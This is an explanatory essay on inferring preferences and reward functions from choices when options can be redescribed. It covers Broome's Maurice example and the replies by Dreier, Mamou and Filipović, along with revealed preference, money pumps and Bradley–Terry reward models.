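# Inferring preferences and rewards from behaviour when options are described differently

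## Preferences, choices and how options are described

Preference inference means working out how someone ranks a set of options from what they choose. Economists infer preferences from purchases, psychologists from choices in the laboratory, and AI developers from people's comparisons of two chatbot answers. Here, an option is a thing someone can choose, under a particular description. The description matters because the observer has to decide which choices involve the same option before inferring a ranking.

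The standard example comes from the philosopher John Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991), and *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) sets it out in detail. A man called Maurice can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. He chooses home over Rome because cities bore him, and Rome over mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, but he chooses mountaineering over home. He explains that turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly, and he does not like to be a coward. He sees turning them down for Rome as cultured rather than cowardly.

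Suppose an observer tries to give each option a number so that Maurice always chooses the option with the higher one. Home must have a higher number than Rome, Rome a higher number than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher number than home, which is impossible. The observer can avoid this by splitting home into two options and assigning 3 to home without cowardice, 2 to Rome, 1 to mountaineering and 0 to home with cowardice. Maurice's choices are then 3 over 2, 2 over 1 and 1 over 0, which no longer form a cycle.

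Philosophers call this move reindividuation, or more plainly redescription. It splits one option into several by adding facts about the context. Context here means whatever varies between choices besides the options as first described, including the alternatives on offer, the wording and the chooser's state. One drawback is that the four numbers also rank home without cowardice above mountaineering, 3 against 1, and nobody can offer Maurice that choice, since the offer of the mountains is what makes staying at home cowardly. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, likens a preference of this sort to a thought experiment. The four numbers also depend on what Maurice said about his reasons. An observer who saw only the three choices could have split mountaineering instead, and this ranking, from best to worst, would fit them equally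 well: "mountaineering when home is the alternative", home, Rome, "mountaineering when Rome is the alternative".

### From choices to an ordering

A preference ordering is a ranking of options that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for every pair of options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Preferences*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates a failure of completeness with someone who cannot tell whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Transitivity means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Most formal work states this condition for "at least as good as", which implies the version for strict preference.

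The best-known argument that a rational person's preferences must be transitive is the money pump. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and who will pay at least a dollar for each exchange she likes. A trader gives her a, then replaces it with c, c with b, and b with a, charging a dollar each time. She ends up with a again, but three dollars poorer. Osborne and Rubinstein leave the reader to judge the argument, since the trick works only on someone who fails to notice it. The argument also depends on the final a being the same option as the first, which is what is in dispute in Maurice's case.

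A preference is an attitude, and an observer's only evidence of it is behaviour. Economists describe the behaviour separately, with a choice function, which is a rule that assigns to every set of options a person might face the one option she takes from it. Three options form three pairs and one full set, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible choice functions. Osborne and Rubinstein note that only six of the 24 come from an ordering, one for each way of ranking three options without ties. Maurice's three choices rule out all six, whatever he would choose from all three options.

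Utility links the two notions. A utility function gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers, so someone with a preference ordering acts as if she were picking the highest number available. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so for Maurice, 100, 7, 6 and −40 would work as well as 3, 2, 1 and 0. A high utility need not mean that the option is good for the person. Someone who consistently picks whatever causes her the most pain is rational in this sense.

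A revealed preference is a preference that an observer attributes to a person based only on their choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and drop mental states, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy economists have largely not gone that far. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, works with a related definition common in economics books: a person prefers A to B if she would choose A, given the choice. He points out that this definition needs repair, because when a person takes one of two equally attractive options, it counts her as preferring the one she took.

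If a person takes A when B was available, the observer can infer only that A is at least as good as B in her ranking. The observer then looks for an ordering that agrees with all such inferences. An ordering in which every option ties would agree with any choices, so Osborne and Rubinstein require the chosen option to be the only best one. The observer can then construct an ordering by finding out what the person takes from the whole set, removing it, finding out what she takes from the rest, and repeating until no options remain. Whether this ordering also predicts her choices from all the other sets depends on consistency conditions that belong with the theorems on framed choices.

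In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) write that economists normally make three assumptions when inferring preferences from choices. They assume that the chooser identifies the available options objectively, that her choices maximise some ordering (her behavioural preferences), and that this ordering is the same as her mental preferences, the attitudes that bear on her well-being. The last assumption fails in their extreme example of a person who, through some fault in his "operating system", always does what makes him least happy. His choices fit an ordering perfectly, but that ordering is the reverse of his real ranking, and an observer could not detect the error from the choices, however consistent they were.

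### When two choices involve the same option

The assumption about identifying options can fail in several ways, and they call for different responses from the observer.

Sometimes the outcome differs, or at least what the chooser can expect of it. Osborne and Rubinstein borrow a case that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957. A man in a strange city walks into a restaurant that offers salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00. He would order steak in a first-rate place, but he doubts this one and orders salmon. The waiter then tells him that fried snails and frog's legs are also available, at $4.50 each. The man detests both, but changes his order to steak. No ranking of the four dishes fits his choices, since salmon would have to be above steak and steak above salmon. But the new dishes suggest to him that the restaurant is good. If the observer counts good steak and poor steak as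 separate options, the ranking runs good steak, salmon, poor steak, snails, frog's legs, and both orders make sense. In another of their examples, a woman invited to parties by a friend and a third person goes to the friend's. When a second friend, on bad terms with the first, invites her as well, she goes to the third person's party, because accepting either friend's invitation would look like taking sides. Here too the added option changes what the choice amounts to, and an observer who ignored the change would misdescribe the choice.

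In other cases only the presentation differs. Osborne and Rubinstein asked visitors to a website to pick one of two roulette wheels. Wheel A gave a 90% chance of nothing, 6% of winning $45, 1% of winning $30 and 3% of losing $15. Wheel B gave a 90% chance of nothing, 7% of winning $45, 1% of losing $10 and 2% of losing $15. About 51% of some 4,000 participants chose A. Another question offered wheels C and D, which gave the same chances of the same sums as A and B respectively, but with one coloured sector of each wheel split into two colours. This makes it easy to see that D is at least as good as C on every colour and better on two, and 93% chose D. If the people who answered the two questions were alike, at least 44% of them (51 + 93 − 100) would choose both A over B and D over C, and so prefer each prospect to the other.

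The division into colours is a frame, meaning a feature of the presentation that affects choice but that the observer treats as irrelevant to the options' worth. Redescribing "A in four colours" and "A in five colours" as different options could make these choices consistent too. Most people would find that much less convincing than in the case of the two steaks, because the money is the same and it is hard to see why anyone should care about the colours.

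A chooser may also picture the options differently from the observer. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of candidates A and B in an alphabetical pile and picks A without looking inside, because he prefers the top of a pile to the bottom. An observer concludes that he thinks A is the better candidate. As long as the piles stay alphabetical, his choices will produce a complete and transitive ranking of candidates, so the observer will see no sign of the mistake. The observer would have to shuffle the pile to discover that the order determines his choices.

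The same kind of mismatch can also make orderly behaviour look disorderly. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a voter who always picks the median candidate, counting from left to right. She picks the third of five candidates, but picks the fourth when the choice is between the third, fourth and fifth. No ranking of candidates allows this, but a ranking of positions (median first, then one to the left of the median, then one to the right) fits it exactly.

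Real choices do not always fall into just one of these groups. Osborne and Rubinstein put two further questions online, both about cameras, and about 1,300 people answered each. In the first, camera A had an average rating of 9.1 and 6 megapixels, camera B had a rating of 8.3 and 9 megapixels, and 48% took A. The second added a camera C that was worse than B on both counts. Almost nobody took C, but A's share fell to 30% and B's rose to 68%. Osborne and Rubinstein offer two explanations. C may draw attention to B, in which case it works as a frame. Or the fact that B beats C outright may give people a reason to choose B, in which case "a camera that clearly beats one of its rivals" starts to look like a description that matters to the buyer, much as "a refusal that would be cowardly" matters to Maurice. The choices fit both explanations, so an observer has to decide between them on some other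 basis. Broome's argument that free redescription makes transitivity empty is about how freely the observer may do so.

### Scores instead of rankings

Economists look for an ordering of options, while machine learning researchers usually look for a reward function, which gives a number to each situation, action or answer. An observer assumes that an agent maximises this function, or a developer trains the agent to do so. A reward model is a trained network that estimates a reward function from human comparisons or other behaviour. For a chatbot, it typically takes a user's request and one possible answer and returns a single number, the score.

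People are not perfectly consistent when they compare answers, so the model has to allow for chance. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It makes the probability that a person chooses A over B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being chosen. If Rome scores 2 and mountaineering scores 1, the probability of choosing Rome is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The size of the difference between scores now affects the probability, whereas for utility it had no meaning. Adding the same amount to every score still leaves the probabilities unchanged.

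Developers fit a reward model to many comparisons in which people picked the better of two answers. They then train the chatbot, by trial and error, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Maurice's choices are a problem for this method too. Suppose he faces each of his three choices many times, equally often, and chooses as he did before 73% of the time. Each gap in score around the circle would have to be 1, but the gaps around a circle always add up to zero. The model fits best when it gives home, Rome and mountaineering the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is also what it would predict for a man who did not care where he went. Splitting home into two options would fix the fit, but a model that scores one answer at a time cannot make this split because its input does not include the other answer the person was offered.

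Four kinds of evidence bear on how far such inferences can go. Philosophical argument can address whether Maurice is entitled to treat home as two different options, and more generally when a difference in description should count. Theorems establish what follows from a given set of options and assumptions, including whether unlimited data would identify one ordering or reward function or leave several possible. Experimenters can change the wording or the alternatives while holding everything else fixed, and measure how much people, animals or language models change their choices. Observing systems in use is the only way to find out what developers treat as the same option in practice and what their systems then do.

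## Broome's argument that free redescription makes transitivity empty

Broome used Maurice to attack a view of rationality that goes back to the philosopher David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), which returns to an argument from *Weighing Goods*, he describes a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational. On this view, a person may rationally prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on her finger, or prefer what she admits is worse for her.

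An extreme Humean stops there, but a moderate Humean adds that a person cannot rationally hold certain preferences together. One limit concerns means and ends. If you prefer A's result to B's and don't care about A and B in themselves, it is irrational to prefer B to A. The other limit is consistency, which includes transitivity and the other axioms of decision theory. Moderate Humeanism appeals to decision theorists because it lets them criticise someone's preferences without saying what is worth wanting. Filipović describes the standard normative theory as a formal version of moderate Humeanism.

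Broome thinks the moderate position is unstable. He starts from the widely accepted claim that rational preferences are transitive. Maurice, who can explain every step of his circle, seems to be a counterexample, and the usual defence is to split "home" into two options. But if people may split options whenever they like, they can make any preferences transitive, and the requirement excludes nothing. To prevent this, we must either limit the splitting or require people to be indifferent between some of the options it produces. Broome argues that doing either means condemning particular preferences as irrational, which a Humean cannot do. In a passage that Mamou quotes, he concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

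Most of the dispute is about the last part of this argument, which Mamou rejects, arguing that decision theory takes the description of the options as given. The claim that free redescription makes transitivity empty is mathematical.

### A proof of the emptiness claim

A menu is the set of options on offer, and we can label every option with the menu it came from. If Maurice can choose between home and Rome, his options become "home from the menu of home and Rome" and "Rome from the menu of home and Rome". Each labelled option occurs on exactly one menu.

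Transitivity applies only when a person prefers X to Y and also prefers Y to Z. To show both preferences in her choices, she would have to reject Y in favour of X once and choose Y over Z once. But Y occurs on only one menu, where she either chooses it or rejects it. Her choices therefore never show both preferences, so they cannot violate transitivity.

When each option is labelled with its menu, an observer can also write down an ordering that fits the person's choices. The observer gives 1 to every labelled option she takes and 0 to every one she leaves. This ranking is complete and transitive, and in every choice she takes the option with the highest number. With three options, orderings produce only six of the 24 possible choice functions without labels, but all 24 with them. If she chooses differently from the same menu on Tuesday, the observer can add the day to the label. But the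 ranking predicts nothing, because any new menu contains only new options, which have no numbers until she has chosen.

Filipović gives a scheme that removes a simple cycle by splitting just one option, without labelling them all. Anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can claim to have this ranking, from best to worst: "A when the alternative is B", B, C, "A when the alternative is C". The scheme works whatever A, B and C are, and whether or not the person has a reason.

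The proof shows that some ordering fits the choices, but not that the person has that ordering in mind. Three options offered in pairs give six labelled options, and a complete ranking of those six involves 15 comparisons. Only three are between options that someone could offer together. The other 12 compare things like "A when the alternative is B" with C, and the observer can fill them in however he likes.

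### Justifiers and required indifference

Broome's principle of individuation limits the splitting by allowing an observer to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. If no justifier separates "A when the alternative is B" from "A when the alternative is C", they are the same option, and the person whose preferences form a cycle has violated transitivity.

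His other remedy, the requirement of indifference, keeps the labels but requires a rational person to be indifferent between two options unless a justifier separates them. Suppose that someone takes A over B from one menu, B over C from the next and C over A from the third, and that no justifier separates the different versions of A, of B or of C. She must then be indifferent between the versions of each option, so her preferences and indifferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. As Filipović points out, Broome regards the two remedies as essentially the same condition.

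A Humean objects to both requirements of indifference and the principle of individuation because they rule out some preferences as irrational, however well those preferences fit with everything else a person wants. If someone must be indifferent between two versions of A, it is irrational for her to prefer one to the other. Anyone who applies the principle of individuation must first decide which differences make a preference rational. But according to the 1993 paper, as quoted by Mamou, a Humean cannot let rationality deny anyone "the right to prefer anything to anything else", so long as the preference is consistent with her others.

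Broome, who is not a Humean, takes a justifier to be a fact that changes how good an outcome is. Mamou reads the principle of individuation as treating Maurice's two versions of staying at home as one outcome. According to Filipović, who cites the pages, Broome lets Maurice distinguish them if refusing the mountains to stay at home really is cowardly, because the cowardice makes that outcome worse. Filipović's reading seems better, since the principle alone does not settle whether cowardice matters.

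It is unclear what else changes the goodness of an outcome. Filipović alters Maurice's story so that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed at home. He would feel silly doing this after refusing to climb one, so he chooses mountaineering over home. He would not feel silly if he had turned down Rome. Feeling silly may make staying at home a worse outcome, or the comparison may just put a thought into his head. Broome does not allow the second sort of effect to count, and Filipović suspects that Broome would reject this redescription, but is far from sure. It is hard to tell whether the value of staying at home has changed without first deciding whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two cases of staying at home as different, which is what the principle was supposed to settle.

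Filipović also asks why Maurice should care about counting as rational. If he minds feeling silly and the theory requires him to ignore it, he can count as rational only by giving up the option he values more. Broome answers, roughly, that transitivity belongs to the logic of "better than": if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Filipović replies that this might constrain what Maurice believes about goodness without constraining what he prefers. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to use Broome's remedies, but they do little to help the moderate Humean, because Broome claimed against her only that consistency needs some outside standard of this kind.

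### Dreier's reply

James Dreier, a philosopher at Brown University, wanted to defend Humeanism. In *Rational preference* (1996), he hopes that decision theory can work as a theory of practical rationality, and says it must play a very large part in any Humean account. He replies to Broome that transitivity still constrains people after redescription, because it constrains preferences that no choice could express.

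Maurice prefers "home when Rome was the alternative" to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. Transitivity therefore requires him to prefer "home when Rome was the alternative" to mountaineering. Dreier calls this a non-practical preference, because nobody can offer Maurice that choice. Maurice can still find out whether he has this preference by imagining that he could stay at home without cowardice and asking whether he would rather do that than climb. If he would still rather climb, his preferences are intransitive even after the redescription.

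Mamou quotes Dreier's version of the interview, where the question is whether Maurice prefers the mountains to home because he cares about how that choice relates to the alternative of staying at home. If Maurice had never noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and did not care, Dreier would call them irrational. Dreier can therefore distinguish between people who behave identically without calling any single preference irrational.

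Filipović accepts that people have preferences that nobody can act on, though it may seem odd to rest a theory of practical rationality on them. Filipović mentions a precedent in Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, one of the foundations of the subject. It uses preferences between "constant acts", which lead to the same outcome whatever the state of the world and which real people rarely get to choose.

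Filipović credits Dreier with introducing non-practical preferences, but the distinction seems to be older. In the 1993 passages that Mamou quotes, Broome already writes that a Humean must accept that rationality does not constrain "practical preferences", and that even a moderate Humean must allow any pattern of them. He probably included the word "practical" to distinguish these preferences from others. Dreier added a defence of Humeanism based on non-practical preferences.

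Dreier does not really dispute Broome's conclusion that the Humean cannot constrain practical preferences, since his own constraint works only when the person's non-practical preferences count too. Broome thinks this conclusion defeats the moderate position. Dreier replies, in a passage that Filipović quotes, that a test covering all of a person's preferences still has practical significance, because whether an action is rational depends on whether the preferences behind it are rational, and that depends on the person's other preferences.

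Dreier's reply is less help to someone who only observes choices. Suppose two men both make Maurice's three choices, but if staying at home were not cowardly, one would rather stay at home than climb and the other would rather climb. The first passes Dreier's test and the second fails it, but their three choices are the same, so the observer has to ask them. The observer must also give up the economists' definition of preference that Broome works with, since it covers only choices that someone could actually face. Dreier has rescued transitivity as a condition on attitudes, but it is still empty for an economist who works from choices alone and allows unlimited redescription.

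### Herb, Mauricette and Alanis

Filipović tests these positions on an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but he likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault. If he treats Fiat as two options, depending on the alternative, his preferences are no longer circular. His ranking from best to worst is then: "Fiat beside Renault", Renault, Volkswagen, "Fiat beside Volkswagen".

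Dreier's test requires Herb to prefer "Fiat beside Renault" to Volkswagen. Given his feelings he probably does, and Filipović adds that one can stipulate it. So Herb passes the test, even though he was meant to be a plain case of irrationality. Filipović objects less to this result than to the lack of any reason for it. The extra preferences do not make Herb's choices less circular, and a defender could supply such preferences for any other cycle. This falls a little short of the emptiness Broome described, because a person who lacks the extra preferences still fails the test.

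Broome can call Herb's preferences irrational, since a Fiat share is no better or worse an investment when it is offered beside a Volkswagen share. Filipović objects that Broome must then explain why Maurice's feeling of silliness might count when Herb's hatred does not, and that a list of permitted feelings would be hard to defend.

A moderate Humean can also say more about Herb than this exchange suggests. If return is his only objective, he does not care about the shares in themselves, and the rule about means and ends already forbids him to prefer one Fiat share to another with the same expected return. If he believes that the return changes with the alternative, his belief is at fault, and Hume allowed that a false judgement could make a preference unreasonable. But Broome's argument is about people who care about the pairing for its own sake. If Herb hates the pairing itself and would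 give up money to avoid it, return is not his only objective, and the Humean has no grounds left for criticising his preference.

Mamou uses two cases to examine what Dreier's test measures. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. She chooses home over Rome because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Mamou finds her choices as reasonable as Maurice's. Yet nothing in her story suggests that she prefers "home when Rome was the alternative" to mountaineering, so he concludes that rationality does not require this preference.

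Dreier could answer that Mamou asks Mauricette a question meant for Maurice. Rome is the option that changes for Mauricette, so the ranking to test is "Rome when mountaineering is the alternative", mountaineering, home, "Rome when home is the alternative". The observer should ask her whether she prefers Rome without homesickness to staying at home, and she probably does. Mamou foresees this kind of reply and objects that people would have to check all their alternative-dependent preferences before they could claim to be rational. He thinks this wrongly puts the burden of proof on the chooser instead of the observer. Another problem with the reply is that the observer must already know which option to split in order to know which question to ask, so the test cannot tell him how to describe the options.

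Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she does prefer "home when Rome was the alternative" to mountaineering, because she enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome more than she enjoys skiing. She passes the test that Mamou attributes to Dreier. Mamou says that this does not justify her choices, since her feeling about Rome and home drives them, and he concludes that passing is not sufficient either. This seems a weaker case, because Alanis's preferences do fit an ordering (home with relief, Rome, mountaineering, home without relief) and Dreier could accept her as rational. Her example does show that a preference can pass the test without being the chooser's reason.

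Maurice, Mauricette and Alanis would look the same to anyone who saw them choose between two options at a time. They might choose differently if all three options were available together. Staying at home would then be cowardly for Maurice, since he would be refusing the mountains, so he would go to Rome, which he ranks first among the remaining options. Mauricette would go mountaineering, because going to Rome would make her homesick. Alanis would stay at home, provided that her relief at avoiding Rome is as great when the mountains are also available.

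These predictions are possible because cowardice, homesickness and relief can carry over from one menu to another. An observer who instead uses labels that each name a whole menu can accommodate whatever the three of them do, because no such label applies to a second menu. So choices can count against a particular claim about someone's reasons, but never against the claim that she has some ordering.

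### Splitting options to save the independence of irrelevant alternatives

Philosophers have had much the same dispute about another condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, adding or removing options that a person does not take should not change which option she takes. If she takes A from a menu of A, B and C, she should also take A when only A and B are on offer.

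In one of the economist Amartya Sen's examples, a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. He takes the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small slice when offered only the medium and the small. Removing the large slice, which he would not have taken anyway, has changed his choice between the other two. Defenders of the condition usually answer that "the medium slice, taken politely" and "the medium slice, taken greedily" are different options.

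Labelling each option with its menu also makes this condition empty, and more directly, because the condition applies only when the same option appears on two menus, and a labelled option appears on only one. Anyone who defends the condition by splitting options therefore needs to stop short of labelling every option this way.

Moral beliefs make it hard to say where to limit redescription. Imagine a man who can take in a stray dog and keep it in his small flat, or leave it on the street. He takes it in. Now suppose he also owns a house with a garden, which he would rather keep letting to tenants. He believes that nobody is obliged to take in a dog, but that it would be wrong to keep one in a flat if he could give it a garden. So he leaves the dog on the street. He chose the flat over the street when those were the only options, but chose the street when there was a third option he did not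 want. His moral view may be mistaken, but it is not obviously incoherent, and plenty of people hold views with this structure.

The defender can split again, into keeping the dog in the flat permissibly and keeping it there wrongly. This creates problems that are mostly hidden in the split between two slices of cake. The condition was meant to let an observer use one ranking across menus, but now he must know the man's moral opinion of each option on each new menu before he can use the ranking at all. Comparing people also becomes harder. A neighbour who sees nothing wrong with keeping a dog in a flat does not believe that "keeping it there wrongly" describes anything that could happen, so the two of them no longer rank the same options. The only non-moral change is that the garden is available, and an observer who lets that fact alone split an option is again labelling options with their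 menus.

The only non-moral change in Maurice's case is that the mountains are available, yet many people let him count "home" as two different options. Anyone who accepts his redescription but rejects the dog owner's needs a reason to treat cowardice and wrongdoing differently. Broome would look for a justifier in both cases. A Humean has to accept what each man says matters to him, and would have to do the same for Herb.

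The case of the man in the strange restaurant, who took the snails as a sign of a good kitchen, is easier than Maurice's. A restaurant could offer good steak or poor steak with or without snails on the menu, so the observer can test this redescription by telling the man how good the kitchen is without changing the menu. Nobody can test Maurice's redescription this way, because removing the option of going to the mountains also removes the cowardice.

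Economists and philosophers also redescribe outcomes to protect other parts of decision theory. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) examine this strategy for Sen's counterexamples and for the axioms behind expected utility, the rule that values a gamble by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. For instance, if losing a gamble feels worse when a sure win was on offer, a theorist can count "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome and keep the rule. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, commenting on Baccelli and Mongin's work on his website, says he would try to keep the simple rule and constrain the utility function. He reports that they think this "utterly unpractical" for regret, and concedes that they may be right. He suggests that for some purposes it may be more convenient to define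 utility over material goods alone and change the rule.

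## Accounts that first ask how the agent represents the options

Broome and Dreier both ask what follows if Maurice splits "home" into two options. Another approach first asks what Maurice takes his options to be. Savage's 1954 theory already requires a description of the world to leave "no relevant aspect undescribed" (quoted in Mamou), so that the consequences include everything the person cares about. Someone choosing between an Italian restaurant and an evening at home has to allow for the restaurant being closed, or having no tiramisu, if those things matter to her.

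Mamou develops this into his "relevance claim", which is that anyone who sets out a decision problem assumes the description already contains every consequence, state and option that matters to the chooser. Suppose a textbook asks which bets you would take on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, and lists only the money you could win. Its author is assuming that you get no pleasure from the colour itself. If you do, the description of each consequence should include the colour.

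Mamou thinks this assumption explains how decision theorists actually work. He also argues for it on the grounds that nobody can sensibly advise a person using a description they do not trust, and that without it, a person caught in an inconsistency could always blame the description instead of her reasoning.

### Mamou's two stages

Mamou wants to use two theories in turn. The first, a theory of representation, does not exist yet. It would use the person's attitudes, as we ordinarily describe them, to determine which formal descriptions of her problem are admissible. We would then use decision theory to test whether her preferences are consistent within the chosen description.

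At most one of Maurice's two descriptions, the one with a single "home" or the one with two, contains exactly what matters to him, and decision theory cannot determine which. It can sometimes show that a description contains too much. For example, a person may like warm rooms, but if the room is equally warm whichever ball she draws, the temperature should make no difference to her bet. But decision theory can never show that a description leaves out something she cares about.

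The division is meant to separate mistakes in describing a problem from mistakes in reasoning about it, since a person can make either without the other. It also affects how we judge framing effects. In the disease problem, many people choose differently when the same results are described as lives saved than when they are described as deaths. Mamou points out that these people are inconsistent only if they take both wordings to describe the same problem.

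Mamou concludes that Broome's argument does not apply to moderate Humeanism, which is a view about preferences among options that someone has already described. It implies nothing about whether there are limits on redescribing options at the earlier stage, when the descriptions are chosen. Mamou thinks Broome has made something like a category mistake.

This seems to move the disagreement without ending it. Suppose a theory of representation required Maurice to treat "home" as a single option. He would then have to ignore the cowardice, which he minds, and a Humean would object to that at either stage. Mamou admits that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed at the first stage, and does not claim to settle that in one paper. He has shown that the axioms of decision theory do not refute moderate Humeanism by themselves.

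### Filipović's objections

Filipović grants that the relevance claim stops people from changing the description once their inconsistency has been pointed out. But this does not help with Herb, the investor whose preferences among car shares form a circle. Herb would insist from the start that it matters to him whether the alternative to Fiat is Volkswagen or Renault. A description containing everything relevant to him therefore has two Fiat options, one for each alternative, and under that description his preferences no longer form a circle.

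This problem arises whenever a person's own interests determine how her options are described. She uses the same interests first to decide what counts as an option and then to rank the options. If she puts Fiat in two places in her ranking, she has some reason for doing so, and that reason also entitles her to count Fiat as two options, so very few preferences would fail a test of consistency.

Banning features that only name the alternative would not help much. Filipović imagines that Herb expects Italian car shares to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. This reason concerns history rather than the menu, but it could support the same split. A Humean can still criticise the belief behind it.

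The alternative is to impose external limits on how options can be redescribed. This requires a justification for ignoring a feature that a person cares about, and consistency alone cannot provide one. Filipović sees no reason in principle why a further normative theory could not. That theory would have to judge whether refusing a climb really is cowardly and whether cowardice is a good enough reason, and the answers would vary with culture and circumstances. Two people with the same preferences and reasons could then differ in rationality because they lived in different places. Transitivity would also lose some of its appeal as a rule, since "preferences should be transitive under the correct description" is much less obvious than "preferences should be transitive".

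Broome can accept most of this, because he already holds that rationality depends on more than consistency. It is more awkward for Mamou, because if the outside theory determines which features count, it has replaced the relevance claim, which then no longer helps solve the emptiness problem.

### Money pumps and a limited role for transitivity

Redescribing options weakens the money pump as a reason to care about transitivity. Suppose Maurice ranks the four options as scored earlier, from home without cowardice at 3 down to home with cowardice at 0. He starts with a place on the mountaineering trip. He pays a little to swap it for Rome, then a little more to stay at home. A trader now offers him the mountains again. This offer makes staying at home cowardly, so Maurice pays to go mountaineering. He has paid three times to end up where he started, although his ranking of the four options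 is transitive.

Broome thinks the trader is cheating, like someone who steals Maurice's shirt and sells it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. He says that if the argument has any practical point, it must be that transitive preferences protect people from trades like these.

Judging by the scores, each of them is partly right. Every swap Maurice pays for moves him up by one point, while the trader's last offer moves him down by three. His losses are therefore poor evidence that he chose badly. But he loses the money even though his preferences are transitive at the finer level, so the money pump gives him no reason to be transitive there.

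Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, had already used this problem against Mamou. A Humean who accepts Mamou's solution must either accept Broome's conclusions or give up money pumps as an effective justification for the axioms. The 2024 paper extends the point to every finer redescription. A trader cannot offer "home without cowardice" because it is not something people can exchange.

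Filipović also doubts that money pumps matter much in practice. He cites a review of more than 100 studies of people violating the axioms, in which Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig found no evidence that anyone had been money-pumped. This lack of evidence does not refute the argument, which is about what could happen to such people. A pump also works only on people who keep trading for options they prefer, so Herb would escape it by taking the first share he found acceptable and then stopping.

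He proposes leaving "home" as one option and accepting that transitivity is not a universal requirement. An option would then be something a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 can still be different options, because the money keeps its history whatever else is on offer. Maurice can be rational even though his preferences remain circular.

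Filipović looks to views such as the psychologist Gigerenzer's theory of ecological rationality to say when transitivity does apply. Gigerenzer judges decision rules by how they perform in a particular environment, on criteria such as accuracy and frugality. If Maurice finds all three options acceptable, a rule of taking the first one offered lets him decide quickly and without cycling between them.

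Filipović calls this a brief draft, and it still lacks the hard part, which is specifying the goal against which performance is measured. Herb wants a high return, so a rule that ranks shares by expected return should serve him better than his feelings do, but it is much harder to say what Maurice's rule should be accurate about. Under the proposal, an observer can learn from choices that someone has no ordering of the plain options, because the same options recur on different menus. However, the observer then has no ordering from which to predict that person's choices.

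### Preferring options for their properties

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people prefer options because of the properties those options have. In Mamou's example, John wants to go to the cinema, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend the evening with him. One property of the outing attracts him and another puts him off. Decision theory begins with John's attitude to the whole outing and does not settle what counts as one outcome. Pettit therefore thinks it must rely on folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires. Mamou agrees that decision theory is incomplete but finds this remedy unsupported.

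Baccelli and Mongin discuss three principles for when two outcomes count as different. The first, which the philosopher Lara Buchak distilled from Pettit's work, says that outcomes are different if and only if they differ in properties that the person wants or wants to avoid. Dreier's principle requires that she actually prefer one outcome to the other, and Broome's requires that it be rational for her to do so. Baccelli and Mongin wonder whether Pettit's principle is separate from Dreier's, since the properties a person wants are her reasons for preferring one outcome to another.

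They would choose Dreier's version if they had to pick one, though it is difficult to apply. A theorist can ask a polite guest why he left the largest slice of cake, but a gambler may not understand the question if asked whether she treats "nothing" as two different outcomes in two lotteries. Where asking is impractical, they would let the theorist assume a preference that makes sense of the choices, which gives Broome's principle a modest use.

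Properties are more useful than context-specific labels for predicting behaviour. If Maurice dislikes being a coward, he will probably also dislike turning down a parachute jump to stay at home. The label "home when mountaineering is the alternative" gives no basis for that prediction. Dietrich and List (2017) formalize the idea for moral theories, showing that a very large class of them can be represented by specifying which properties matter in each context and how they matter. An observer who borrows this method still has to restrict which properties can matter. If "on sale beside Volkswagen" can matter to Herb, the observer can fit his circular choices as easily as before.

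Fumagalli (2020), in *On the Individuation of Choice Options*, treats the emptiness problem as one of four worries about redescribing options. The others are that redescription makes decision theory unfalsifiable, demands too much of decision theorists and undermines the theory's internal coherence. He draws on descriptive and normative work to assess how well several criteria for individuating options address these worries. Filipović sees little difference, in normative theory, between Fumagalli's answers to the emptiness problem and those of Broome or Mamou.

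### Baccelli and Mongin's check

Baccelli and Mongin think all these principles share the weakness of judging a redescription as it stands, however sketchy. They find three common defects in redescriptions. A redescription may be incomplete, including a consideration in some outcomes but not in others. It may be unconnected to existing work in decision theory on the same consideration. And it may save an axiom only trivially, by ensuring that the axiom no longer applies to the example. They would prefer the axiom to require the puzzling choice once the problem is properly described.

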